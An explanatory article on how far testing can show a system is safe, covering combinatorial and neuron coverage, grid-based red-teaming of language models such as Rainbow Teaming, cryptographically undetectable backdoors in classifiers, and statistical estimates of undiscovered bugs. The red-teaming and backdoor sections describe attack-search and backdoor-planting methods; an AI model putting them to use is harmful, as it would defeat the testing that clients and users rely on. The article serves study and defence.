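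Some evidence suggests that combinations matter for AI as well. Kuhn describes a model trained to spot aircraft in 21,151 satellite images of Southern California that did worse on images of Northern California. A model trained on only 10,849 northern images showed no drop in performance on southern ones. The southern set lacked 12 percent of the pairs of attribute values found in the northern set, while the northern set lacked only 2 percent of those found in the southern set. This is a single comparison, but it shows that a larger dataset can have more serious gaps than a smaller one.

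NIST's limit of six comes from failures that people ran into and reported, so it does not show how many conditions an attack might combine. A failure that requires ten attributes to each have a particular value will occur about once in ten million random uses, and may never be recorded. Kuhn also observes that software with more testing or more users has fewer single-factor failures, because people have already found the easy ones. An attacker can deliberately keep adding conditions until an attack succeeds.

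Tests can also fail to reach code that runs on only a small set of inputs. Kuhn gives a theorem that connects code coverage to coverage of pairs of input values. If tests include 80 percent of all pairs, and every branch of a program runs on more than 20 percent of pairs, the tests must reach every branch, because the two groups of pairs overlap. The theorem does not cover a branch that runs only on one rare combination, which is the kind of branch an attacker would look for.

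### Neuron coverage

Before language models became the main concern, researchers tried to adapt code coverage to neural networks by counting neurons, the units inside a network, instead of lines of code. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) counted a neuron as covered if at least one test input pushed its activation above a chosen threshold. It searched for inputs that activated new neurons and on which several similar networks disagreed, and found thousands of wrong answers, including some from networks for self-driving cars.

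Looking for disagreements between networks may have contributed more to finding defects than neuron coverage did. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated tests specifically to raise neuron coverage. These tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and led the networks to give a narrower range of answers.

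Neuron coverage is a doubtful measure partly because it considers neurons one at a time, while a network's answer depends on patterns across many of them. A thousand neurons that are each either on or off can form 2^1000 patterns, but two inputs with opposite activations are enough to turn every neuron on at least once. Kuhn concluded in 2023 that neuron coverage is an indirect measure with an unclear relation to how well a network handles its inputs. It can still help a test generator find unusual inputs, but high coverage is poor evidence of safety.

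### Grids of attacks

Testers of language models commonly sort attacks into a grid, with kinds of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other, to see which combinations they have neglected. Without the grid, an automated attacker that finds one successful trick tends to keep producing variations of it.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) turned the grid into a search method. Its main safety experiment used ten kinds of harm and ten styles, such as role play, slang and emotional manipulation. The program keeps the best attack found so far in each of the 100 cells. In each round, a language model rewrites a prompt from this archive to fit the harm and style of a chosen cell. The program sends the new prompt to the target, and a judge model compares the target's answer with its answer to the cell's current prompt. The prompt that drew the more harmful answer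 stays in the cell. A trick that works in one cell can thus spread to others, but it can't displace the prompts in every cell. For every model tested, more than 90 percent of the resulting prompts succeeded.

An archive that keeps only one prompt per cell discards a second attack that is equally good but works differently. *RainbowPlus*, by Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025), keeps several prompts in each cell and scores many candidates together. Against one small open model, it collected 10,418 distinct prompts, compared with 100 for the older design. The extra prompts give developers more material for repairs, but the number of cells, which is the denominator when measuring coverage, did not change.

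Instead of choosing categories, some testers measure diversity with an embedding model, which turns each prompt into a list of numbers so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together. They then report the average distance between two prompts. This average soon levels off as more ideas are tried, so it barely distinguishes a broad campaign from a much broader one. Suppose a campaign tries k ideas, and the prompts for each idea form a tight cluster, with all clusters equally large and at distance d from one another. Two random prompts belong to different clusters with probability 1 − 1/k, so the average distance is d × (1 − 1/k). Ten ideas give 0.9d and a thousand give 0.999d, so trying a hundred times as many ideas raises the average by only 11%.

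Other formulas can recover the number of clusters among the tested inputs, but no distance between those inputs shows how many clusters the whole input space contains. An embedding may also measure the wrong kind of difference. For example, it can place two spellings of the same request very close together, even though a filter blocks one and misses the other.

### What a cell leaves untested

A cell with a successful attack shows that at least one prompt of that type got through, if the judge was right. It doesn't show how easily an attacker would find another. A cell in which every attack failed shows only that this searcher, with this budget, did not get through there. People sometimes use "coverage" for both, so a report should say whether a full grid means attacks succeeded in every cell or only that testers tried every cell.

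Each cell also covers an enormous number of possible prompts. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of exactly 20 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^50 makes sense, 10^50 sensible prompts remain. A grid of 100 cells would then average 10^48 sensible prompts per cell, not counting longer prompts or whole conversations.

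The prompts that cause a failure can make up a small part of a cell. Suppose one in a million of the prompts that a searcher would generate for a cell causes a failure. A search that draws 1,000 of them independently will miss the failure 99.9 percent of the time, and the cell will still count as tested. Testers can divide the cell more finely, but then they need more tests. Adding one attribute with two values doubles the number of full combinations, so a campaign that had covered every combination may now cover only half.

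Attributes and techniques that nobody listed are the hardest omissions to deal with. Lanus and Freeman observe that people expect AI systems to operate in an "open universe" and resist defining its boundaries, and that testers may not know beforehand which conditions affect a system. To check whether the attributes already on a list matter, they describe leaving one combination out of the training data, training a new model from scratch and seeing whether it does worse on that combination. For aircraft in satellite images, the hour of the day affected performance but the maximum viewing angle didn't. Repeating this for a large language model would be extremely expensive, and the method cannot identify attributes missing from the list.

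*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper from the company Bud Ecosystem, sensibly argues that testers can measure coverage directly only if they know the whole set of possible findings or have a proper way to sample from it. In open-ended work, it recommends that they report the number of distinct, confirmed findings but not present it as a fraction of all vulnerabilities. Estimating how many vulnerabilities remain undiscovered requires further assumptions about how the findings arrived.

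### What Rice's theorem rules out

If tests can't cover the input space, an alternative is to try to prove that the system is safe. People sometimes cite Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, as a reason why this is impossible. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether it ever outputs a certain word, not properties of its text, such as its length. It states that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide, in finite time, whether any given program has it.

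The proof starts from the assumption that a safety checker can always tell whether a program ever outputs "boom". Given any program Q, one can write a new program that runs Q with its output hidden and outputs "boom" when Q finishes. The new program outputs "boom" exactly if Q stops. The checker could therefore tell, for every program, whether it stops, which Alan Turing had shown no procedure can do.

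The theorem rules out only a procedure that works for all programs and always gives an answer. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* lists the methods that remain possible: proofs about particular programs, checkers that sometimes answer "don't know" but are never wrong, languages restricted enough to make the question decidable, and exhaustive checks of systems with finitely many states. The theorem doesn't show that any particular program is unsafe, or even that its safety is hard to prove.

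Rice's theorem is mostly irrelevant to a language model on its own. If the model's inputs and outputs have maximum lengths and it calculates with a fixed number of digits, it has finitely many possible inputs, and a procedure that tries them all would eventually finish. There are too many prompts to do this in practice, but that limit comes from time and computing power rather than from the theorem. The theorem becomes more relevant when a model can write and run its own programs without a fixed limit on time or memory.

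### Failures that someone planted

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a result that is more troubling for testers. It considers a client who pays a malicious contractor to train a classifier, for example to decide on loan applications. The contractor wants to keep a backdoor, a secret way to change the decision on any application by altering it slightly.

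Their general construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The contractor adds a check to an honest classifier. If certain small details of the input form a valid signature of the rest, the classifier gives the decision the contractor wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before. The contractor can sign any application, but ordinary applications practically never contain a valid signature.

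A tester who can only send inputs and read the answers cannot feasibly find even one input on which the honest and altered classifiers differ, because that would require forging a signature. If the signature scheme has the usual 128-bit security, running a billion tests a second for a hundred years would give roughly a one in 10^20 chance of finding such an input. In combinatorial testing terms, the backdoor is an interaction between hundreds of factors, whereas the accidental failures NIST studied involved at most six.

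This result assumes a malicious trainer, a tester with realistic computing power and, as is standard in cryptography, signatures that nobody can forge. It also assumes the tester can only send inputs, and someone who can inspect the network might notice the machinery that checks signatures. For that case Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues have another construction, in which the contractor tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Even a client with the complete model and the training data can't feasibly tell that anything is wrong. The proof covers random Fourier features, a fairly simple training method, and assumes that a certain mathematical problem about noisy data is hard. It does not extend to the way developers train large language models.

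The result shows that no amount of black-box testing can exclude a backdoor of this kind, whatever coverage the testers report. It doesn't show that accidental failures are as well hidden, since they have no cryptography to protect them. A client who worries about such a backdoor has to control who trains the model and how. Changing the model without first finding the backdoor may also help. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that this can remove the effect of backdoors for some simple kinds of task.

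### Proved items, tested items and complete checks

Some parts of a safety claim can be written as a finite list. In *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance*, the testers choose a fixed version of the system and list its obligations, the specific things that must be true of it. An obligation stays open until someone proves it under stated assumptions, even if a test finds no violation.

Suppose the company lists 20 obligations. One says that no answer may reach a user before the filter has checked it. A programmer may be able to prove this for every input, because it concerns ordinary code around the model. Another says that the filter must recognise every dangerous answer, which the company can only test. If the company has proved 12 obligations, tested seven without finding a violation and not yet examined one, it can say that it has examined 95 percent of the list. But the eight unproved obligations,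 40 percent of the list, may account for nearly all of the risk. If the company changes the system, it must also check whether the 12 proofs still apply.

The company may be able to check an obligation completely if it restricts the inputs. Suppose it replaces the free text box with ten menus of five options each. The menus allow 9,765,625 possible requests, and the company can run all of them in about 27 hours at 100 a second. If the system always gives the same answer to the same request, and the company can judge all the answers reliably, the result covers every request a user can make through the menus.

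If the answers are partly random, showing with 95 percent confidence that one particular request fails less than once in 1,000 times takes 2,995 runs without a failure, and doing so for every request takes about 29 billion. If the system remembers the previous request, there are about 95 trillion sequences of two requests, and testing them at 100 a second would take 30,000 years. Restricting the outputs is sometimes easier. If the code correctly limits the system to showing one of 500 approved texts, nothing a user types can make it show any other text. With either restriction, the company gives up much of what makes a general assistant useful.

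A complete check can include an attacker who reacts to the defence, if the attacker's possible moves are also listed. *Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) treats the defence of a computer network as a game in which attacker and defender take turns. Each machine is in one of five conditions, such as clean, compromised or isolated. Ten machines would have 9,765,625 possible combinations of conditions, before counting whose turn it is and what the players have done so far.

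The program first marks every position that breaks the safety requirement. It then works backwards, marking a position where the attacker moves if at least one move leads to a marked position, and a position where the defender moves if every move does. If the starting position is still unmarked when there is nothing left to mark, the defender has a strategy that works against everything the listed attacker can do. Otherwise, no such strategy exists.

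This is a much stronger result than a clean record against a million attacks, but it depends on the two lists. Hsain and Almuhammadi prove that taking moves away from the attacker never worsens the defender's position, so an analyst can get a favourable answer by assuming a weak attacker. The safety requirement may also leave out something users care about. Two of the networks Hsain and Almuhammadi analysed passed the check, but under simulated attack one kept an average of 80.7 percent of its machines clean and the other only 22.7 percent.

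## Estimating what remains undiscovered

Testers who can't list everything a system might do can still estimate how much they have missed from how often each finding turned up. If thousands of tests keep producing the same few behaviours, more tests of that kind will probably find little. If many behaviours turned up only once, the tests have probably missed others. Ecologists have used this reasoning for decades to estimate how many species they failed to catch. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied their methods to software.

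An ecologist studying rain forest insects catches a sample and counts how many belong to each species. Böhme treats a test input as an insect and the type of behaviour it produces as its species. The tester decides what counts as a type, such as a path through the code or a particular crash. Böhme's main hypothesis is that the rare types in a sample contain almost all the information about the undiscovered ones. A type that appeared 5,000 times would have appeared in nearly any sample, but one that appeared once could easily have been missed.

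Suppose the company's testers sort their 10,000 attack attempts by what the assistant did, such as refusing outright, asking a question or answering a harmless version of the request. They find 82 types of behaviour, none of them a failure. Twelve types occurred once and four occurred twice.

### The chance of something new

The Good-Turing method estimates the missing mass, the probability that the next test shows a type not seen before. Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

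A natural estimate of the chance that a fresh test shows a new type is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of types that occurred exactly once in n tests. If we remove one of the n tests at random, f₁/n is the probability that its type doesn't occur among the other n − 1, and the removed test is equivalent to a fresh test run after those n − 1.

The algebra confirms this. Let p_i be the probability that a test shows type i, and suppose the tests are independent. Type i is still missing after n tests with probability (1 − p_i)^n, so the expected missing mass is

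Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n

Type i occurs exactly once with probability n p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1). Adding this up over all types gives the expected value of f₁, and dividing by n gives

E(f₁)/n = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1)

The exponents in the two sums differ only by one, so f₁/n slightly overestimates the missing mass on average. With thousands of tests, the difference is negligible.

The company's estimate is 12/10,000, or 0.12 percent. If the testers continue in the same way, they can expect to find the next new type after about 833 more attempts. The usual large-sample standard error is √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, where f₂ is the number of types that occurred twice. Here it is 0.045 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.03 to 0.21 percent.

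Böhme tried the method on libjpeg-turbo, an image library that many browsers use, with the fuzzer AFL. After 12 hours AFL had run 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once. The estimated missing mass was therefore about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimate fell to about 8 in ten million.

AFL's own display, by contrast, showed the time since the last new path, which was about 18 minutes after 12 hours and 31 seconds after 24 hours. Someone relying on this figure might have thought that discoveries were speeding up. Böhme found that an estimate based on it could change by up to four orders of magnitude within seconds.

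### The number of types still missing

A missing mass of 0.12 percent might belong to one type or to thousands. The Chao1 estimate, which Anne Chao proposed in 1984, gives a lower limit on how many types are missing. It compares the number of types that occurred once with the number that occurred twice.

Let f₀ be the number of missing types. Its expected value is Σ (1 − p_i)^n. The expected number of types that occur exactly twice is n(n − 1)/2 × Σ p_i² (1 − p_i)^(n−2). The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that the square of a sum of products is at most the product of the two sums of squares, so

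(Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1))² ≤ Σ (1 − p_i)^n × Σ p_i² (1 − p_i)^(n−2)

The left side is (E(f₁)/n)², and the right side is E(f₀) × 2E(f₂)/(n(n − 1)). Rearranging, and ignoring the factor (n − 1)/n, gives

E(f₀) ≥ E(f₁)² / (2E(f₂))

Testers then substitute the counts they observed. For the company, 12²/(2 × 4) gives about 18 missing types, so there are about 100 in total. The testers have found about 82 percent of the types, but those types account for an estimated 99.88 percent of attempts.

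The two sides are equal if all types are equally likely. Otherwise, there may be many more missing types than the formula gives, because a huge number of extremely rare types can be absent from the sample. Small changes in the counts also change the estimate a lot. If one of the 12 types that occurred once had occurred twice, the estimate would have been 12 missing types. If one of the four that occurred twice had occurred only once, it would have been 28.

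The libjpeg-turbo campaign shows how much the estimate can change over time. Applying Chao1 to Böhme's counts gives an estimated total of about 6,370 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was nearly 1,000 above this final one, even though Chao1 is supposed to give a lower limit. The 24-hour estimate was below the number of paths AFL eventually found.

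Böhme also describes a formula for predicting how many new types further tests will find. It uses the estimate of f₀ and assumes that the rate of discovery falls exponentially. Another 10,000 attempts by the company should reveal about nine new types and reduce the missing mass to about 0.06 percent. Ecologists usually avoid predicting beyond twice the original sample size, because the errors grow the further ahead they predict.

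### When the estimate limits the chance of an error

In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) recalls a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much residual risk was acceptable. Individual researchers decided mostly from experience, and Böhme wanted to give them a number to use instead.

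He divides each type of behaviour into two, depending on whether the run exposes an error. If no run has exposed one, none of the error types has appeared, and the harmless types keep their counts. The missing mass is the total probability of the types that have not appeared. It includes all the error types, so it is at least as large as the probability that the next test exposes an error.

This requires independent tests, including the next one, from a single fixed distribution. The checker, human or automated, must also recognise every error. If it records a dangerous answer as an ordinary one, the error is counted under a type already seen, so the missing mass does not include it. Böhme gives the example of a fuzzer that triggers a privilege escalation but cannot detect it.

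Böhme accounts for random behaviour by treating a program's random choices as part of the input, so one test of a language model would consist of a prompt and the random draws behind the answer. Memory is harder to handle because each test may affect the next if an assistant remembers earlier conversations. Böhme recommends restoring the same state before every run.

John Rushby, a computer scientist, had pointed out in the early 1990s that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour is continuous, whereas a program may react quite differently to two almost identical inputs. The Good-Turing estimate avoids this objection because it doesn't assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. It predicts only how often new behaviour will appear, not what that behaviour will be.

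However, the Good-Turing estimate often gives a weak upper limit on the failure rate. The company's figure of 0.12 percent is four times the 0.03 percent from the rule of three. The Good-Turing estimate, f₁/n, counts all new behaviour, harmless or not, so it exceeds 3/n whenever more than three types occurred once. For libjpeg-turbo after 12 hours, the rule of three gives about 5 in 100 million, roughly 150 times lower than the Good-Turing figure. Since both calculations assume independent tests from a fixed distribution, a tester who only wants an upper limit on the failure rate can usually get a lower one by counting clean runs.

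The missing mass is more useful as a warning, because the assistant still does something new about once in 833 attempts, and nobody has examined those new behaviors.

The Good-Turing estimate, like coverage, depends on how the testers choose to classify behaviour. If they classify it too coarsely, the warning disappears. With only two types, "failure" and "no failure", their 10,000 clean runs contain no type that occurred exactly once, so the estimate is zero, which no finite number of tests could justify. If they instead treat every different wording of an answer as a separate type, the estimate may approach 100 percent.

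Repeated ideas can also hide new behaviour. Suppose again that the 10,000 attempts are 200 ideas, each reworded 50 times. A type of behaviour that only one idea produces might then appear 50 times and no longer count as rare. If 12 types each came from a single idea, counting ideas instead of attempts would give an estimated missing mass of 12/200, or 6 percent.

Even if every assumption holds, the estimate applies only to inputs that the searcher can generate. Böhme's example is an Android app that fails when the battery is low. A fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never find this failure, however small its missing mass becomes. He describes the remaining risk as the chance of discovery by an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient fuzzer.

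### Searchers that learn

Good-Turing and Chao1 assume that the probability of each type stays the same throughout a campaign. AFL changes these probabilities by design. When an input reaches a new path, AFL saves the input and alters it to make more, so nearby paths become more likely. Böhme calls this change in the sampling distribution adaptive bias.

Suppose one input in a million gets past a check at the start of a program, and behind the check are 50 types of behaviour. Once the fuzzer has saved an input that passes, it produces each type once in 1,000 tests. Finding that input therefore raises the missing mass from about one in a million to about 5 percent. The earlier figure was correct for the next test, but a tester who used it to predict the rest of the campaign would have stopped too soon. People who attack AI systems create the same problem when they find a trick that works and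 then try variations of it.

Böhme argued that adaptive bias should shrink over time, because the fuzzer makes fewer discoveries and so changes its behaviour less. To test this, he ran AFL on six open-source programs, with ten campaigns of 100 hours each. He reported reasonably small errors that shrank as AFL generated more inputs.

Coverage was harder to predict early in a campaign. Ten minutes into fuzzing libjpeg-turbo, AFL had covered 70.5 percent of statements, and the formula predicted 71.7 percent after 15 minutes. The actual figure was 83.3 percent, a jump that Böhme attributed to adaptive sampling. After an hour, the prediction for the second hour was correct to the first decimal place. For this program, that result supports his argument, but it doesn't rule out a late discovery that opens a large new area of code.

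Ecologists also search more intensively where they have already found something, and they have ways to correct for it. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator weights each observation by one divided by its probability of entering the sample, so an observation with a 10 percent chance of being included counts as ten. Böhme suggested developing similar corrections for fuzzers, and comparing predictions with later results while a campaign is still running. In 2021 he, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz published *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, about fuzzers such as AFL that use partial information about a program's code.

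In *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) model a fuzzer as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next step depends only on the current state. If the state includes everything the fuzzer has saved, the rule for choosing the next input stays fixed even as particular inputs become more or less likely. They used this model to study how often a fuzzer triggers bugs in the long run, and evaluated nine fuzzers on 18 sets of benchmark software.

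### Checking estimates of the maximum

Many fuzzing researchers want to know the maximum amount of code a fuzzer could ever reach. If that maximum is 60 percent of a program, a campaign that has reached 59 percent is nearly complete. Methods like Chao1 can estimate the maximum, but researchers can check the estimates only on programs whose true maximum they know. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers have mostly used small programs, which a fuzzer can explore until nothing new appears. An estimator that works on these may fail on large ones.

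Liyanage and colleagues propose two checks on estimates of the maximum amount of code a fuzzer can reach. The first would use 100 artificial programs of about 100,000 lines each, including some code that no input can reach, so that the right answer is known in advance. The second uses 32 real programs and changes the interval at which results are grouped. Researchers usually record which parts of the code the fuzzer reached in each interval of, for example, 15 minutes. Using 5 or 60 minutes instead shouldn't change the estimate much. If it does, the estimate depends on an arbitrary choice and is unreliable.

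This was a plan for a study, so it contained no results. But Liyanage and colleagues cite a reason for concern in 2024 work by Kuznetsov and others, who used similar estimators to predict how many mutants tests could detect. The estimates proved unreliable when the researchers changed the unit of sampling, for example from individual test methods to whole classes of tests.

Deciding when to stop may be easier than estimating the maximum. According to Liyanage and colleagues, earlier research found that a reliable time to stop is when the number of types seen twice reaches the number seen once, although they wanted to verify this. By that rule, the company should continue, because four types occurred twice and 12 occurred once. The libjpeg-turbo campaign should also continue, because after 24 hours 42 types had occurred twice and 95 once, although Böhme suggested that it was probably time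 to stop.

### From fuzzers to users

A fuzzer's missing mass depends on how it generates inputs, which may have little to do with how people use the program. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the same estimate to beta testing, in which users try a program before its general release. They treat each report as an independent draw from the user population and each distinct defect as a type. If s defects each appear in exactly one of n reports, the estimated probability that a user will encounter a defect that testing missed is s/n.

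Their theorem starts from a population with two parts. One part contains ordinary types, each with its own probability. The other is a reservoir of endlessly many types, each so rare that no two draws from it ever match. Let r be the total probability of the reservoir. If the repeated types occur n₁, n₂ and so on times, and s types occur once, the probability of the sample is proportional to

p₁^n₁ × p₂^n₂ × … × r^s

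This expression is largest when each probability equals its share of the sample, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of r is s/n. The model counts every type that occurred once as part of the reservoir, including fairly common defects that happened to appear only once, so on average s/n overstates the probability of meeting a missed defect.

The "upper bound" in the title applies only to this average. In one simulation, with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the average estimate was 29.3 percent and the average true value was 27.7 percent. But the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53 percent of samples. With 100 encounters, that share rose to 89 percent. A developer who wants 95 percent confidence needs to add a margin for chance.

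The records must also include every encounter with a defect, even repeats. A bug tracker that merges duplicates may list each defect exactly once, which would make s equal to n and put the estimate at 100 percent. For the estimate to apply to all users, the records must also include sessions in which nothing went wrong. Suppose 1,000 people try a program, 50 of them each report one defect, and five defects appear in only one report. Dividing five by the 50 reports gives an estimated 10 percent chance that the next defect report describes a new defect. Dividing five by the 1,000 people gives an estimated 0.5 percent chance that the next user meets a new defect.

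One defect can mask another, as when a program crashes at sign-in and nobody gets any further. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that this doesn't invalidate the estimate, because the masked defects can't affect more users than the defect masking them. However, their estimate applies only to the program as it stands. If a tenth of users hit a known sign-in bug, fixing it sends all of them into code they had never reached, so the developer needs new reports and a new estimate.

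This approach doesn't require a separate operational profile, because the users' own behaviour supplies one. It works only if later users behave like the beta testers, which attackers don't.

### What two searchers find in common

Testers can also estimate a total by comparing the findings of two searchers. Biologists do something similar to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, and later make a second catch. If a quarter of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. With n₁ fish in the first catch, n₂ in the second and m in both, this capture-recapture method estimates the total as

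N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) contains figures that allow a calculation of this kind for bugs. Writing for Google's security team Project Zero, Groß compared two tools that look for vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer designed for such software, and BigSleep uses a language model to read code and write tests. From April to September 2026, BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37, with an overlap of 25 percent. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the overlap was roughly 60 percent.

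The estimated total depends on what these percentages are a share of. If they are shares of all the distinct vulnerabilities that either tool found, a 25 percent overlap gives m = 0.25 × (45 + 37 − m), so m is about 16. The estimated total is then about 101, of which the tools found about 66. With a 60 percent overlap, m is about 31 and the estimated total is about 54, nearly all of which the tools found.

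| If the overlap is a share of | Estimated total at 25% | Estimated total at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| all vulnerabilities found by either tool | about 101 | about 54 |
| BigSleep's 45 | about 148 | about 62 |
| Fuzzilli's 37 | about 180 | about 75 |

The right-hand column is only an illustration, because the 60 percent figure came from a different set of vulnerabilities. Still, the number left to find could range from about three to more than 100, depending on how much overlap there is and how it is defined.

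Groß warns that comparing bug reports tends to underestimate the overlap. One likely reason is that developers can repair a bug found by Fuzzilli before BigSleep runs. Both tools test newly added code, but Fuzzilli usually starts on a change within a few hours, while BigSleep runs once a day.

Suppose a program contains 100 bugs, and each of two tools would find 50 of them, including 25 that both would find. The formula gives 50 × 50/25 = 100. Now suppose developers repair ten of the 25 shared bugs after one tool has found them but before the other does, and each tool was first to find five of the ten. Each tool then finds 45 bugs, 15 of them in common, and the formula gives 45 × 45/15 = 135. The repairs increase the estimate of how many bugs the program originally had, even though they make the program safer.

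The way people count reports can have a similar effect. The tracker initially showed 178 vulnerability reports from Fuzzilli and 95 from BigSleep. Groß removed those marked as duplicates or intended behaviour and kept only reports that a repair explicitly mentioned, which left 37 from Fuzzilli and 45 from BigSleep. He describes one Fuzzilli report that the system opened and closed on the same day without a developer. It was probably a duplicate that the software had failed to recognise, and it closed when someone repaired the other copy. When two tools report the same bug, this filter can remove one of the reports and hide the overlap.

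The capture-recapture formula also assumes that finding a bug with one tool makes it no more or less likely that the other will find it. In practice, some bugs are easy for both tools to find. Suppose 40 of 100 bugs are easy, and each tool finds 90 percent of those but only 5 percent of the other 60. Each tool finds 39 bugs, about 33 of them in common, and the formula estimates a total of only 47.

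Tools with different strengths cause the opposite error, making the formula overstate the total. If BigSleep tends to miss the bugs Fuzzilli finds, their findings overlap less than they would by chance. Groß concluded that a substantial share of vulnerabilities could be found by only one of the two approaches, and recommended using both. That recommendation is safer than any of the totals in the table because it doesn't assume that the tools are independent or that the set of bugs is fixed.

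The set of bugs in software under active development rarely stays fixed. In *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025) studied about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions on 878 open-source projects. Code coverage continued to rise, but fuzzing found many of the bugs early because they were already in the code when regular fuzzing began. They also cite a 2021 study in which recent code changes had introduced 77 percent of the bugs that fuzzing found. An estimate of the bugs remaining in a program may therefore be a poor guide to how many it has a few months later.

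### A plateau without a ceiling

A discovery curve can flatten before the searcher has found nearly everything it can. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* gives a counterexample to a common way of estimating how much a searcher can find in total. It considers a fixed set of problems, such as bugs, and a searcher that repeatedly tries to find each one, using the same method every time and learning nothing between attempts. All the preprint's figures come from formulas rather than experiments.

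In both of its models, one attempt finds a randomly chosen bug with an average probability of 0.1, and the results of two attempts on the same bug have a correlation of 0.1. The models differ in how difficulty is distributed across bugs.

In the first, the chance of finding a bug in one attempt varies across bugs according to a beta distribution with parameters 0.9 and 8.1, so many bugs are hard to find but none is impossible. In the second, the searcher has a 19 percent chance per attempt of finding each of 10 out of every 19 bugs and no chance of finding the other nine. The following table gives the average share of bugs found, calculated from the preprint's formulas.

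| Attempts per bug | Every bug is findable | Nine in 19 are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 10 | 51.6% | 46.2% |
| 20 | 67.5% | 51.9% |
| 100 | 90.3% | 52.6% |
| 1,000 | 98.7% | 52.6% |
| no limit | 100% | 52.6% |

The curves are identical for the first two attempts, because the share of bugs found by then depends only on the average and the correlation. From the third attempt on, the share also depends on other features of the distribution. Someone who knew only the average and the correlation could not tell whether the searcher would eventually find every bug or only about 53 percent of them.

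Watching the curve for longer helps distinguish these two models, but it can't prove that a ceiling exists. Suppose the nine impossible bugs in the second model are instead very hard to find, with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt. After 1,000 attempts the searcher has found 52.7 percent of the bugs, almost the same as before, and the curve looks flat. After ten million attempts it has found more than 99.99 percent. A tester who stopped at 1,000 would have no practical way to tell whether the remaining bugs were impossible to find or just very hard to find.

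The preprint notes that very small chances of success can be a practical barrier even where no strict ceiling exists. The difference between the two may not matter to a developer with a fixed budget, but it matters a great deal if an attacker can make many more attempts or has a method that makes the same bugs easy to find. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, one AI model's search of Firefox led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs, and a later model identified 271 vulnerabilities.

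## What a more capable searcher finds in well-tested software

Firefox is a hard test for a new searcher because Mozilla's staff and outside researchers have fuzzed and reviewed its public code for decades. In early 2026, security researchers at Anthropic had the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 look for bugs in it. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, the model went through nearly 6,000 C++ files and produced 112 distinct reports. Of these, 22 concerned security, and Mozilla fixed them in Firefox 148. Fourteen were of high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity bugs as Mozilla had fixed in all of 2025.

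The other 90 bugs were less serious. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* notes that some were the kind fuzzers usually find, but the model also found kinds of logic error that fuzzers had missed.

Mozilla then tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that this model had identified. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a few of them. One was 20 years old, and another was in code that Mozilla and outsiders had fuzzed extensively. A very small web page could trigger a third by giving a table more than 65,535 rows, too many for the 16 bits that Firefox used to count them. Firefox had a limit to prevent this, but one special setting bypassed it. A model can work out such a combination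 by reading the code, without the trial and error that a fuzzer needs to find it.

### What the 271 and the 423 count

Mozilla fixed 31 security bugs in April 2025 and 423 in April 2026, according to Buntz's *Who has access to Claude Mythos-tier models (and beyond) will redefine cybersecurity* (2026). The 2025 average was 21.5 a month, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026), so a forecast for April 2026 based on that average would have been too low by a factor of nearly 20.

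Besides the 271, the total for April 2026 includes 41 bugs that outsiders reported and 111 that Mozilla found itself. Mozilla divides the 111 roughly equally among bugs that Mythos Preview found but Mozilla fixed in other releases, bugs that other models found, and bugs found through fuzzing and other techniques. Even without the 271, the month's total would have been seven times the 2025 average.

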